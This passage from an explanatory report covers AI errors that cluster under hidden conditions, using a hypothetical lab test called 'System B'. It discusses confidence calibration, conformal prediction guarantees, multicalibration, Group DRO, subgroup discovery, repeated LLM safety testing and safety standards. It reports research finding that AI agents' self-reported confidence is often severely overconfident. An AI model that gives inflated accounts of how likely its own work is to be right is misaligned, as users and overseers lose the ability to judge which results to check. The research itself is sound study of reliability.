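This seems to count in favour of condition-dependent error, because changes in reliability kept people alert. The flight simulation tested whether busy people kept checking, while the assembly-line game tested whether people with nothing else to do could work out where errors would fall. The two results therefore need not conflict, even though people in the game did best when Marvin's errors followed a strict rule. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, also gives attention a central role in complacency.

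The conflict mostly disappears if we consider how often people encountered the unreliable periods. In the flight simulation, a bad period came every 20 minutes, so people were often reminded that the routine could fail. System B's bad condition covers only 2% of uses. If it comes in long, rare spells, users will first see a long run of perfect results, which is even steadier than the constant routine in the simulation. They will then probably be paying little attention when half the results start to be wrong.

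Users who can recognise the condition that makes a system fail can learn when to distrust it and also when to pay attention to it. A pilot who knows that a routine fails in icy weather can concentrate on other tasks in warm air and watch the routine closely when ice forms. The pilot can't divide attention this way if errors are equally likely at all times, or if they depend on a hidden condition that makes some moments riskier without the pilot knowing which.

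The explanation that reconciles the two experiments remains untested. No experiment described here compared a uniform error rate with errors that depend on a rare hidden condition while people were busy with other work, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Stated confidence as a warning

A system could make up for what users don't know by telling them when it is likely to be wrong. To do this, its stated confidence must be both well calibrated and higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues call the second property discrimination and measure it by AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

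If System B displays "99% sure" beside every result, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its discrimination is 0.5, counting ties as half. If it instead displays "100% sure" in the usual condition and "50% sure" in the bad one, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination rises to about 0.995 and a user can see which results to check.

To produce the second display, System B would need some information about bilirubin, because a system's confidence can vary only with information it has. Sometimes a system has information that the user lacks, as when a program analyses details of an X-ray that a doctor can't see. Its confidence can then reveal a condition hidden from the user. But the condition can also prevent the system from giving a warning, as happened when Tesla's software failed to detect that glare or fog had impaired its cameras.

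Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates the tasks a model gets right from those it fails, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

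Even the improvement on τ-bench is modest. The team's detailed results show that agents were still severely overconfident. For most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better, and 26 tasks are too few for precise estimates. On GAIA, most models' confidence helped somewhat in choosing which tasks to set aside, although it had not improved over time.

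These results apply to the confidence a model reports in its own work. Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, or have another model judge its work. Rabanser and colleagues tested self-reports because ordinary users of the leading models can't see that activity, and a second model adds cost and delay.

Users also have to interpret a system's confidence correctly. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy described an experiment in which people combined an AI's assessment with their own. They treated the two as independent, although both partly reflected the same information. People became more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Accurately reporting uncertainty can therefore make decisions worse in the cases where users most need help.

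A general warning about errors requires no knowledge of the hidden condition. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. For System B, though, a general warning would apply equally to the 98% of results that are always right.

Brief training may not be enough either. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers concluded that a good algorithm and a short training session don't ensure safety in places such as hospitals and aircraft. They recommend testing algorithms together with the people who will use them, and including cases where the algorithm performs badly. For System B, such a test would have to include enough patients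 with high bilirubin, which is hard to arrange if nobody knows yet that bilirubin matters.

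## Can a guarantee hold in every condition?

An average error rate gives some protection even in conditions that nobody has thought of. As the weighted sum showed, if a system errs in a share a of all uses, its error rate in any group that makes up a share d of uses is at most a/d. System B reaches this limit, since 1% divided by 2% is 50%.

By the same formula, a buyer who wants to be sure of an error rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up 2% of uses or more needs an average error rate of at most 0.02%. To show that with 95% confidence, testers need about 15,000 uses in a row without an error, compared with about 300 to show that the average is below 1%.

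A version for individuals comes from Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. At most a share d of people can face an error rate above a/d, whatever the data look like. With an average of 1%, at most one person in ten faces an error rate above 10%. Colombo also gives a formula that is tighter when error rates vary little from person to person. If V is the variance of those rates, then for all but a share d of people the error rate is at most

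a + √(V(1 − d)/d)

If the rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, at most 2% of people face an error rate above 8%. For System B, V is 0.0049 and the formula gives 50% again. But V has to be estimated, and Colombo does this by grouping each person with the most similar people in the data, so the estimate can miss differences that come from an unrecorded condition.

### Ranges that are right for most people

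Much of the research on such guarantees is about ranges, such as "your blood pressure will fall by 3 to 21 mmHg". A range that doesn't contain the true value counts as an error. *Conformal prediction* is a method of producing ranges with a guaranteed average error rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. Suppose a clinic wants ranges that are right for 80% of patients:

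1. The clinic divides its past patients into two sets and uses the first to build any formula that predicts the fall in blood pressure.
2. It applies the formula to the second set, here only nine patients, and notes how far each prediction was from the truth. Say the errors were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 15 mmHg.
3. It multiplies 80% by the number of these patients plus one, which gives 8, and takes the eighth-smallest error, 9 mmHg, as its margin.
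4. It gives each new patient the predicted fall plus or minus 9. For a predicted fall of 12 mmHg, the range is 3 to 21.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the patient's true value. A bad prediction formula makes the ranges wider but doesn't change this chance.

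The 80% is *marginal* coverage, an average over everyone who might come to the clinic. *Conditional* coverage is how often the ranges are right for one kind of patient. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor whose ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. This can happen if 4% of patients are under 25 and the ranges are right for 99% of the rest.

The procedure allows this because it gives every case the same margin. In a simulation in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) made outcomes five times as variable for a fifth of cases as for the rest. Even if the predictions were otherwise perfect, a single margin chosen for 80% coverage would cover the outcome in about 93% of the easy cases and 28% of the hard ones. Lee and Ren saw the same kind of failure with a straight-line formula and a single margin. When they used a model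 that also estimated how variable the outcomes were, split conformal prediction did about equally well on the easy and hard cases. Conditional coverage can therefore be good in practice even though the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

### Why no method can guarantee it for every individual

Ideally, a range would be right 95% of the time for patients of every exact age, weight and blood pressure. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that no method can guarantee this for every possible population from a finite sample and still give useful ranges. Vovk shows that a method with this guarantee must give an infinitely long range at least 95% of the time for almost any patient whose exact measurements have no chance of recurring. If the method chooses between two diagnoses instead, its answer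 must include each one at least 95% of the time, so it nearly always includes both.

The proof compares two populations that can't be told apart from the data. Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 patients, and its method predicts a finite range of drug outcomes for people who weigh between 70.000 and 70.001 kg. If one person in 100,000 falls in that interval, there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 did. Now suppose a second population is identical except that outcomes for people in the interval vary enormously. A sample from the second population would almost certainly look like a sample from the first, so the method would give the same finite range, which would nearly always be wrong in the second population. A guarantee has to hold in both populations, so the method can't give a finite range in either, except in the 5% of cases where it is allowed to be wrong.

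Vovk points out that a useless method can satisfy the guarantee by reporting "any value at all" 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise. Like Basu's example of a confidence interval that ignores the data, this method is right as often as required but gives no information about the true value.

The result doesn't apply to features whose values recur, such as blood group, because the clinic can use past patients with exactly the same value. It also doesn't apply if the clinic can assume that outcomes change smoothly with weight, since data on people who weigh 69 or 71 kg then help predict the outcome for someone who weighs 70 kg. Under smoothness and some other technical conditions, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the right coverage for each individual as the sample grows. Its average coverage is guaranteed for a sample of any size. Vovk notes that exact guarantees for individuals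 are possible under the stronger assumption that outcomes follow a linear formula with normally distributed errors.

These assumptions may be reasonable, but they are least secure when errors depend on hidden conditions. If System B's error rate jumps from zero to one half when bilirubin passes some threshold, its accuracy on patients slightly below the threshold is a poor guide to its accuracy on those slightly above it. A finite sample can't rule out such a jump in a narrow enough interval, for the same reason that the proof works.

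### What it costs to cover every large group

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible. Suppose the clinic gives up on a guarantee for each individual and wants ranges that are right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up 10% of patients or more. The clinic can easily get this from the a/d bound by using ranges that are right for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if every error falls in one group that makes up 10% of patients, the error rate there is 0.5%/10% = 5%.

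They proved that no method can do much better if the guarantee has to hold for every population and the recorded features vary continuously. On average, its ranges must be about as long as the shortest ones that are right 99.5% of the time. (The exact result includes a small adjustment for methods that sometimes give an empty range.)

The reason is that "every group" includes groups made up of patients with extreme outcomes. No two patients have exactly the same measurements, so you can pick out any set of patients on a list by their measurements alone, including the 10% whose outcomes turned out to be the most extreme for people like them. The proof shows that the guarantee must hold for this group too. The ranges must then contain 95% of this group's outcomes, so they have to be wide enough to miss only 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, of all outcomes.

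How much wider the ranges must be depends on how common extreme errors are. If prediction errors follow a normal curve, 99.5% ranges are 43% wider than 95% ranges. To protect every group of 2% or more, the clinic would need 99.9% ranges, which are 68% wider than 95% ranges. That might be acceptable. But if errors follow a curve with much heavier tails (Student's t with two degrees of freedom), 99.5% ranges are more than three times as wide as 95% ranges. The clinic also needs more data, because split conformal prediction requires at least 19 patients in the second set for a 95% range, 199 for 99.5% and 999 for 99.9%.

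The clinic can use narrower margins if it lists the groups it cares about. Barber and colleagues' method calculates a margin for each listed group and gives each patient the largest margin among the groups they belong to. If the margin is 8 mmHg for women and 11 mmHg for people over 65, a woman of 70 gets 11 mmHg.

The list must not be too rich for the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of patients that the groups on the list can divide up in every possible way. For example, if the clinic records ten measurements and lists every group of the form "patients within a certain distance of this one", the list is infinitely long but its VC dimension is only 11. When the dimension is small compared with the number of patients in the smallest group, the ranges are nearly as short as this kind of method allows. When it exceeds about twice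 the sample size, a closely related guarantee again requires ranges as wide as those from the crude bound. Barber and colleagues leave open which lists are most useful and how to calculate the margins quickly for a long list.

### Separate calibration for named groups

The simplest list divides people into groups that don't overlap. The clinic can then run split conformal prediction separately in each group, and the guarantee holds in each. Vovk argues for this by noting that if ranges are wrong for 10% of men and no women, both groups can object to calling the error rate 5%.

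He tested the idea on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. With one threshold for all messages, the error rate averaged 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. With a separate threshold for each type, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2% respectively. Separate thresholds also allow different targets. The filter's owner may prefer a stricter target for genuine email, because losing a genuine email does more harm than letting some spam through.

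Each group needs its own data, and Vovk suggests keeping groups above about 100 cases, which can be hard in medicine. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied conformal prediction to pictures of seven skin conditions. The method met its overall target, but it included the right diagnosis too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than necessary for ordinary moles. They also give a hypothetical case in which a method with 90% coverage overall includes the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients but only 62% of black patients, who make up 5% of the total. Coverage for that group could be even lower, because with an overall error rate of 10%, the a/d bound for a group of 5% is 200%, which doesn't limit the group's error rate.

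Mehrtens and colleagues doubt that hospitals can collect enough data for every combination of skin colour, sex and disease. They add that a hospital with that much data might be better off using it to improve the classifier.

### The Alzheimer's audit

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, show what happens when groups are small. They studied forecasts of brain markers and cognitive test scores in two collections of data on Alzheimer's disease, with 400 and 658 participants. They checked patients grouped by nine features, including genetic risk, age, race and severity of disease. For eight of the nine features they chose the group at highest risk before looking at the results. (The ninth was sex, where they chose men by convention.)

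They compared two standard methods, one that uses the same margin for everyone and one that calibrates each group separately. Across two forecasting models and targets of 90% and 95%, they checked 68 combinations. In 57 of them, a standard method fell more than 1 percentage point short of its target for the chosen group. The shared margin fell short for 44% of the high-risk groups and separate calibration for 71%, so the detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that all 57 failures came from the shared margin.

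Some results from the smaller collection, for one model and a target of 95%, show why neither method is safe. The last group is patients who scored above 4 on the CDR-SB, a scale of dementia severity that runs from 0 to 18:

| Group | Shared margin | Separate calibration | Zhong and colleagues' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Two copies of the risk gene APOE4 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
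| CDR-SB above 4 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

Separate calibration fails when a group has too few cases. With n past cases, the widest margin the data can support is the largest past error, and a new case has an n/(n + 1) chance of falling within it. That chance is 50% with one case, 90% with nine and 95% with 19. Strictly, a conformal method that targets 95% coverage should give an infinite range when it has fewer than 19 cases, but Zhong and colleagues used the largest error because an infinite range is no use to a doctor.

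The shared margin, by contrast, fails because some groups, which Zhong and colleagues call heavy-tailed, have large errors more often than the population as a whole. More data won't help, because the margin would settle at a value that is still too small for these groups. Among groups with plenty of cases, coverage fell as the group's tail grew heavier relative to the population's, with a correlation of −0.83.

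Their repair calibrates each group separately but pools errors from ten rounds of testing, which raises the typical number of cases from about 17 to 78. It also never uses a smaller margin than the shared one. For patients with a CDR-SB above 4, the ranges became about 60% wider than they would be with a shared margin from the same pooled data. The repair could not fully help patients who had both a CDR-SB above 4 and the risk gene, because only about 12 past cases were available. Their coverage stayed near 91%, about what n/(n + 1) predicts.

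The percentages for single groups are rough (the one for a CDR-SB above 4 comes from 40 visits), but the overall pattern is better supported. Under the shared margin, groups defined by genetic risk or severity fell short of the target by an average of 6.1 points. Groups defined by sex, age, education and race met the target on average, although people over 80 fell about 5 points short. A hospital that checked only the usual demographic groups would have missed most of the problem.

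### Multicalibration

Calibrating each group separately becomes impractical when there are thousands of overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a guarantee for that case called *multicalibration*. It applies to stated probabilities rather than ranges, and it requires them to match the actual frequencies within every group on a long list. System B's "99% sure" fails this test if the list includes patients with jaundice.

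*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A program finds the group in which the stated probabilities are furthest from the truth, corrects them for that group, and repeats until the error in every group is within a tolerance. This resembles the way Roth and Tolbert reconcile two models that disagree.

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, according to *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021). Ten yes-or-no features define 59,049 groups if, for each feature, a group can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore it. Twenty features define about 3.5 billion groups, but the logarithm doubles.

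Searching for the groups is harder because their number grows exponentially with the number of features. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* reports that experiments with one leading method used at most three features, which gave roughly 14 to 28 groups. The guarantee covers only groups that someone specified in advance or that the search found.

Multicalibration has also seen little use in industry. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say this is partly because developers find it hard to name the groups, and partly because methods were slow or made predictions worse in other ways. Their method, developed at Meta, doesn't need a list of named groups and often improves other measures of performance.

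A multicalibrated system can still make as many errors as before. If System B's developer records bilirubin, multicalibration would change the label on the affected results to "50% sure", but half of those results would still be wrong.

### Training for the worst group

Developers can also try to reduce the errors themselves. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss over its examples, so a rare group has little influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss under the worst possible mix of a list of groups. The loss under any mix is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore trains the model to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest.

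*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies this to patients grouped by which medical tests their doctors ordered. Doctors' ordering habits change over time, and a model trained for the worst-performing group is protected against any change in the proportions of the groups included in training.

In an experiment on predicting people's income in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 8% with ordinary training to 56%, and average accuracy from 55% to 70%. A related method designed to handle changes in the data without using named groups reached only 3% in the worst group.

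A developer who judged systems only by their worst group would prefer a uniform error rate of 2% to System B's average of 1%, even though average accuracy would be lower. That choice is sensible if the mix of groups is unknown, but not if a laboratory can send the rare group to another test.

Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that a low training loss on a small group doesn't ensure high accuracy on new examples from that group. For example, a model can fit a few dozen training examples of a rare disease perfectly and still misdiagnose a new patient.

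### Limiting the spread of error rates

Lee and Ren's method needs no list of named groups. It limits how unevenly errors are spread among neighbourhoods, which are groups of people with similar recorded features. If the error rate in a neighbourhood is e, the probability that two independent cases from it are both errors is e². Lee and Ren estimate the average of e² from pairs of past cases, giving more weight to pairs in which both cases are close to a randomly chosen point. They then widen the ranges until this average is no more than the square of the target error rate.

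The same calculation showed how often two backup programs fail together. The average of e² is 0.0001 for System A and 0.005 for System B. The square roots are 1% and 7.1%, so only System A would meet a target of 1%.

Limiting the average of e² also limits how many neighbourhoods can have a high error rate. With a target of 10%, ordinary conformal prediction allows half of all neighbourhoods to have an error rate of 20%, while Lee and Ren's guarantee allows at most a quarter. Using cubes instead of squares would reduce this to an eighth but take much more data, and Lee and Ren recommend squares for most purposes.

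In the simulation where a fifth of cases were highly variable, the method gave wider ranges than split conformal prediction when the prediction model was poor, and similar ranges when the model was good. The exact guarantee applies to averages over neighbourhoods, so the error rate for particular individuals within a neighbourhood can still be much higher.

### Conditions missing from the records

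All of these methods depend on what someone has recorded. Suppose a hospital has never measured bilirubin, and 2% of patients in every group it can define have high bilirubin. System B's error rate is then 1% in each of those groups. Separate calibration would change nothing, "99% sure" would satisfy multicalibration, and Lee and Ren's test would give System B the same score as System A. A program that searches for groups automatically has the same limitation, because it can build them only from the features it receives.

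Recorded features help to the extent that they are related to the hidden condition. If high bilirubin is more common among older patients, a hospital that compares error rates by age will find a higher rate in that group. It can then give all older patients a second test, though it still can't tell which of them need it.

Protecting the groups on a list can harm a group that isn't on it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that when the list is incomplete, there is some omitted group for which Group DRO either brings no improvement over ordinary training or can produce a model with a higher error rate. The model may gain accuracy on the listed groups by losing it on omitted groups, whose error rates nobody is measuring.

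The a/d bound does apply to groups that nobody has recorded, provided the mix in use is the same as in the test.

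## How can hidden conditions be found, and harm limited until then?

A developer can't protect patients with high bilirubin until somebody finds out that bilirubin matters, which can take a long time. Pulse oximeters gave doctors misleading readings for patients with dark skin for decades before most doctors heard of the problem. People keep using a system in the meantime, so its owners need ways to find hidden conditions and to limit the harm from those they haven't found yet.

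### How many cases a random test needs

If a condition covers a share w of uses, a randomly chosen case misses it with probability 1 − w, and n random cases all miss it with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the size of test that has a 95% chance of including at least one case from the condition:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − w)

For System B's bad condition, w is 2% and n is 148.3, so the test needs 149 cases. A test of 100 cases has an 87% chance of revealing the condition. According to *Sample size, power and effect size revisited*, the chance of revealing a problem that affects 2% of cases falls to 64% with 50 cases and 45% with 30.

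Including a patient with high bilirubin is not enough, because System B is right about half of these patients. To see at least one error, the laboratory needs about twice as many cases:

| Condition's share of uses | Cases needed to include it | Cases needed to see an error, if half the results there are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers are for one condition. If patients fall into 50 kinds that each make up 2% of the total, a test of 149 cases will miss two or three kinds on average, and the laboratory needs about 340 cases for a 95% chance of including every kind. The cases must also be drawn independently and at random from the mix of cases seen in use. If 149 blood samples come from only ten patients, the chance that any of those patients has high bilirubin is 18%.

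Testing on randomly chosen cases works even if nobody has thought of the condition, but someone has to know the right answer for every case, which makes large tests expensive.

### From a failure to its condition

Suppose a laboratory has found five wrong results and wants to know what the patients have in common. It has recorded 1,000 yes-or-no features for each patient. If the features are unrelated and each is true of half of all patients, about 31 will be true of all five by chance. With ten wrong results, only about one feature will match by chance, but it takes about 1,000 uses of System B to produce ten errors.

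Features in real data are related to one another, so a search can pick the wrong one even with plenty of data. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes simulated medical trials in which the true subgroup depended on patients' oestrogen-receptor levels and whether they had reached menopause. The search program sometimes chose age instead of menopause. In larger trials it found the true condition more often, but it chose age about as often as in smaller ones.

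A laboratory that blames age for System B's errors and retests only patients over 70 will miss every young patient with jaundice.

People also disagree about what a set of failures has in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues asked 15 people to look at groups of photographs in which a program had failed to detect an object. Two automatic methods had chosen most of the groups, and others were random samples of the program's mistakes. The participants described the kind of photograph they thought the program failed on, and the team tested each description on new photographs.

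Descriptions were more often correct for the automatic groups than for the random ones, so the methods helped. But different people often gave different explanations for the same group. Descriptions that fitted most of a group's photographs were also no more likely to be correct than those that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues warn that a company could waste effort collecting pictures of stop signs in snow when snow was not causing the errors.

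A laboratory that suspects bilirubin can test this by dividing normal blood samples in two, adding bilirubin to one half of each and comparing the results. The halves are otherwise identical, so age can't explain any difference between them.

### Looking for weak groups

The simplest way to search for hidden conditions is to break down error rates by each recorded feature. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, 160 questions about codes in linked tables. It answered 102 correctly. Its error rate was 65% on questions that required a chain of three table lookups and 7.5% on the rest. The team had built this difficulty into the questions, so the result shows only that the method can recover a large effect.

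Comparing many features produces some large gaps by chance. Repantis and colleagues therefore looked for gaps in half of the questions, used randomly shuffled labels to estimate how large a gap chance could produce, and checked the gaps that exceeded this estimate on the other half. This caution makes real gaps harder to confirm. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, the method confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be roughly 36 to 47 points for the method to confirm it in 80% of simulations. System B's gap is 50 points, but a test of 160 patients would include only about three with high bilirubin. Reporting by subgroup also can't reveal a feature that nobody recorded.

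Automatic methods look for hidden conditions by starting from a model's mistakes instead of a list of groups. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used image-recognition networks that first identify features, such as a bird's size, and then use them to name the subject. Their program groups the networks' mistakes by the features involved. They tested it on four collections of images with known weak groups. In the groups it found that matched a known weak group, an average of 78% to 100% of the ten most typical images belonged to that weak group, depending on the collection and the network. Older methods scored 0% to 86%.

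The program can also find causes of error that a familiar explanation misses. Networks are known to do poorly on land birds photographed over water, but one network got about 80% of them right. The program traced many of the mistakes to misjudged size. However, it needs a list of features and training images labelled with them. A condition missing from the list can still cause errors, but the program cannot identify it.

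Testers can also look for failures in rare kinds of case. In software, as Littlewood and colleagues explain, testers often sort inputs by the function they use or the part of the program they run. With ten tests of each kind, a kind that makes up 0.1% of uses is tested as much as any other, whereas a random test would need 10,000 cases to include ten of that kind on average. Testing by category suits debug testing, but its raw error rate is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use. It also depends on the testers' categories, so ten tests of every function in System B's software might include no patient with high bilirubin.

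A chatbot can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so a single good answer is weak evidence. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small language models 5,694 prompts designed to test their safety. They collected five answers to each prompt, and then 150 new ones:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
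| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

Sampling five answers per prompt was enough to estimate the average but missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing none in five tries and a 22% chance of producing none in 150.

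Broadwater and Broadwater also used the first five answers to guide a search, training a program to rank the prompts that had not yet failed by how likely they were to fail. For Qwen, the top tenth of this ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed in the longer test, compared with 10% expected by chance. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well. But about three-quarters of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth, and a search based on similarity seems least likely to find a new kind of failure.

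Some of the extra failures may not be real. An AI model judged the answers, and in a sample of 200, a human checker disagreed with about a fifth of its "failure" verdicts. More tries give the judge more chances to wrongly report a failure. Repeating a prompt also changes only the random choices in the answer, so it can't reveal that another wording would fail. If a program always gives the same output, running it 150 times shows no more than running it once.

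### Planning for unknown hazards on the road

None of these searches can prove that no hidden condition remains. Under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), car manufacturers should plan for this. The standard covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera can't make out the road in low sun. The standard's term for the feature of a situation that sets off the dangerous behaviour is "triggering condition".

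The standard sorts driving situations by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), engineers test known hazardous situations to find the exact point at which the car goes from failing to being safe. To find unknown hazards, they look for real situations that nobody has tested yet. When they find one, they can change the system or restrict its use.

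Manufacturers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous situations is acceptable and keep monitoring cars after sale, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). If the limit is one dangerous event per million kilometres, a manufacturer needs about three million kilometres without such an event to be 95% confident of meeting it. Those kilometres must have the same mix of weather, roads and traffic as ordinary driving. Counting dangerous events instead of all errors takes account of conditions in which errors coincide with high stakes.

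Testers can also estimate what share of future cases will be of a kind they have not seen. According to a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, it is roughly the share of test cases whose kind occurred exactly once. If 50 of 10,000 test drives included a situation that occurred on no other drive, about 0.5% of future drives will include a new one. But this works only if testers can recognise a new situation. A blood sample with high bilirubin may look like any other, in which case a laboratory would not count it as new.

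ISO began the process of revising the standard in October 2025, according to its catalogue entry.

### Declaring where a system may operate

A manufacturer can limit a system to conditions where there is good evidence that it works, such as motorways in dry weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. This limit mainly removes the danger of a shift in the mix of conditions, because the system should not be in use where nobody has tested it.

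A declared domain can help even if nobody knows the true condition. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients come from its liver clinic, and 20% of those have high bilirubin. The clinic's high-bilirubin patients are then 1% of all patients, and suppose they are half of everyone with high bilirubin. If the hospital doesn't use System B in the clinic, the error rate among its other patients falls from 1% to about 0.53%. However, the clinic's patients must all have another test, which four-fifths of them don't need.

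This assumes that someone can tell when the system has left its domain. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest warning users when the system nears the edge of its domain or adding a safety margin, but they note that the edge can be hard to detect. They describe checking whether a domain is right as an open research question.

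A single limit can also rule out safe uses. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested an AI driving model with noisy sensor data and found that one overall limit on noise was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. Separate limits would allow more driving, but the car would have to recognise which scenario it was in.

### Fisher's randomisation

Ronald Fisher dealt with hidden conditions in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Soil varies across a field in ways that nobody can fully measure. If an experimenter puts a new fertiliser on the plots nearest a river, a larger crop there may be due to the soil. Fisher therefore assigned fertilisers to plots at random. The soil is still uneven, but it can favour one fertiliser only by chance, and the experimenter can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

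The same method helps a chemist whose laboratory warms up during the day. Suppose the warmth adds 6 mg to every afternoon reading. If the chemist weighs 50 untreated filters in the morning and 50 treated ones in the afternoon, the comparison will be wrong by 6 mg, and weighing more filters will not reduce the error. If the chemist weighs them in random order, the warmth typically changes the comparison by only about 0.6 mg, and weighing more filters will reduce that.

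Randomisation has turned an error shared by all the readings in a group into scatter, which averaging can reduce, but each afternoon reading is still 6 mg too high. Similarly, in a randomised drug trial that used System B, the two groups would have about the same share of patients with high bilirubin. The test would therefore be unlikely to favour either drug by much, but half of the patients with high bilirubin would still get wrong results.

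Randomisation requires the experimenter to control who or what gets each treatment. This has few drawbacks in a laboratory, but in medicine it means that doctors can't choose the treatment they think best for each patient. Randomisation can also stop an opponent from choosing the condition, such as which side of a coin faces up before it is tossed.

### Retrying with a changed input

Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, gives the details of the experiment in which he and Paul Ammann retried failed programs with slightly different inputs. The programs processed positions on a radar screen, with coordinates between −40 and 40. After a failure, Ammann and Knight moved every point a small distance in a random direction and ran the program again. They did this for seven faults:

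| Failures that remained | Three retries, moving points 0.001 | One retry, moving points 0.1 | Three retries, moving points 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 6.2 | 99% | 87% | 75% |
| Fault 9.1 | 97% | 39% | 7% |
| Fault 7.1 | 80% | 26% | 3% |
| Each of the other four | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The regions of inputs that triggered the faults varied greatly in size. Ammann and Knight mapped slices through two of them. They could map one with test points 0.2 apart, but placed the points only 0.000001 apart for the other. Even the smallest change to an input would usually move it out of a region that narrow.

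Extra retries helped less than one might expect. If each retry for fault 6.2 had an independent 87% chance of failing, 66% of failures would have remained after three retries, but 75% did. Retries were more likely to fail on some inputs than on others, so a retry was more likely to fail if the previous one had, as with backup programs.

Retrying with a slightly changed input can break up a run of errors if the change is enough to avoid the condition that causes them. This takes extra time, and it works only if the input can change slightly without changing the right answer. It would not help with System B if the laboratory only warmed the sample by a degree, because bilirubin would be as high as before.

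Something must also detect the failure, and Ammann and Knight assumed a perfect check in their calculations. One possible check is to run a program on several versions of the same input and look for unexpected differences between the outputs. In *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991) inserted faults into commercial programs, tried this check on them, and concluded that it can be effective. The check will miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer every time.

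### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person or another method. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an AI system should get credit for reliable behaviour when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks for human review. Under an ordinary accuracy score, the missing answer would often count as a mistake.

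The benefit depends on which cases the system declines. If System B declines a random 10% of patients, its error rate on the rest is still 1%. Suppose it instead chooses the 10% using a weak warning sign, such as a slight yellow tint in the sample, and they include half of the patients with high bilirubin. Its error rate on the rest then falls to about 0.56%.

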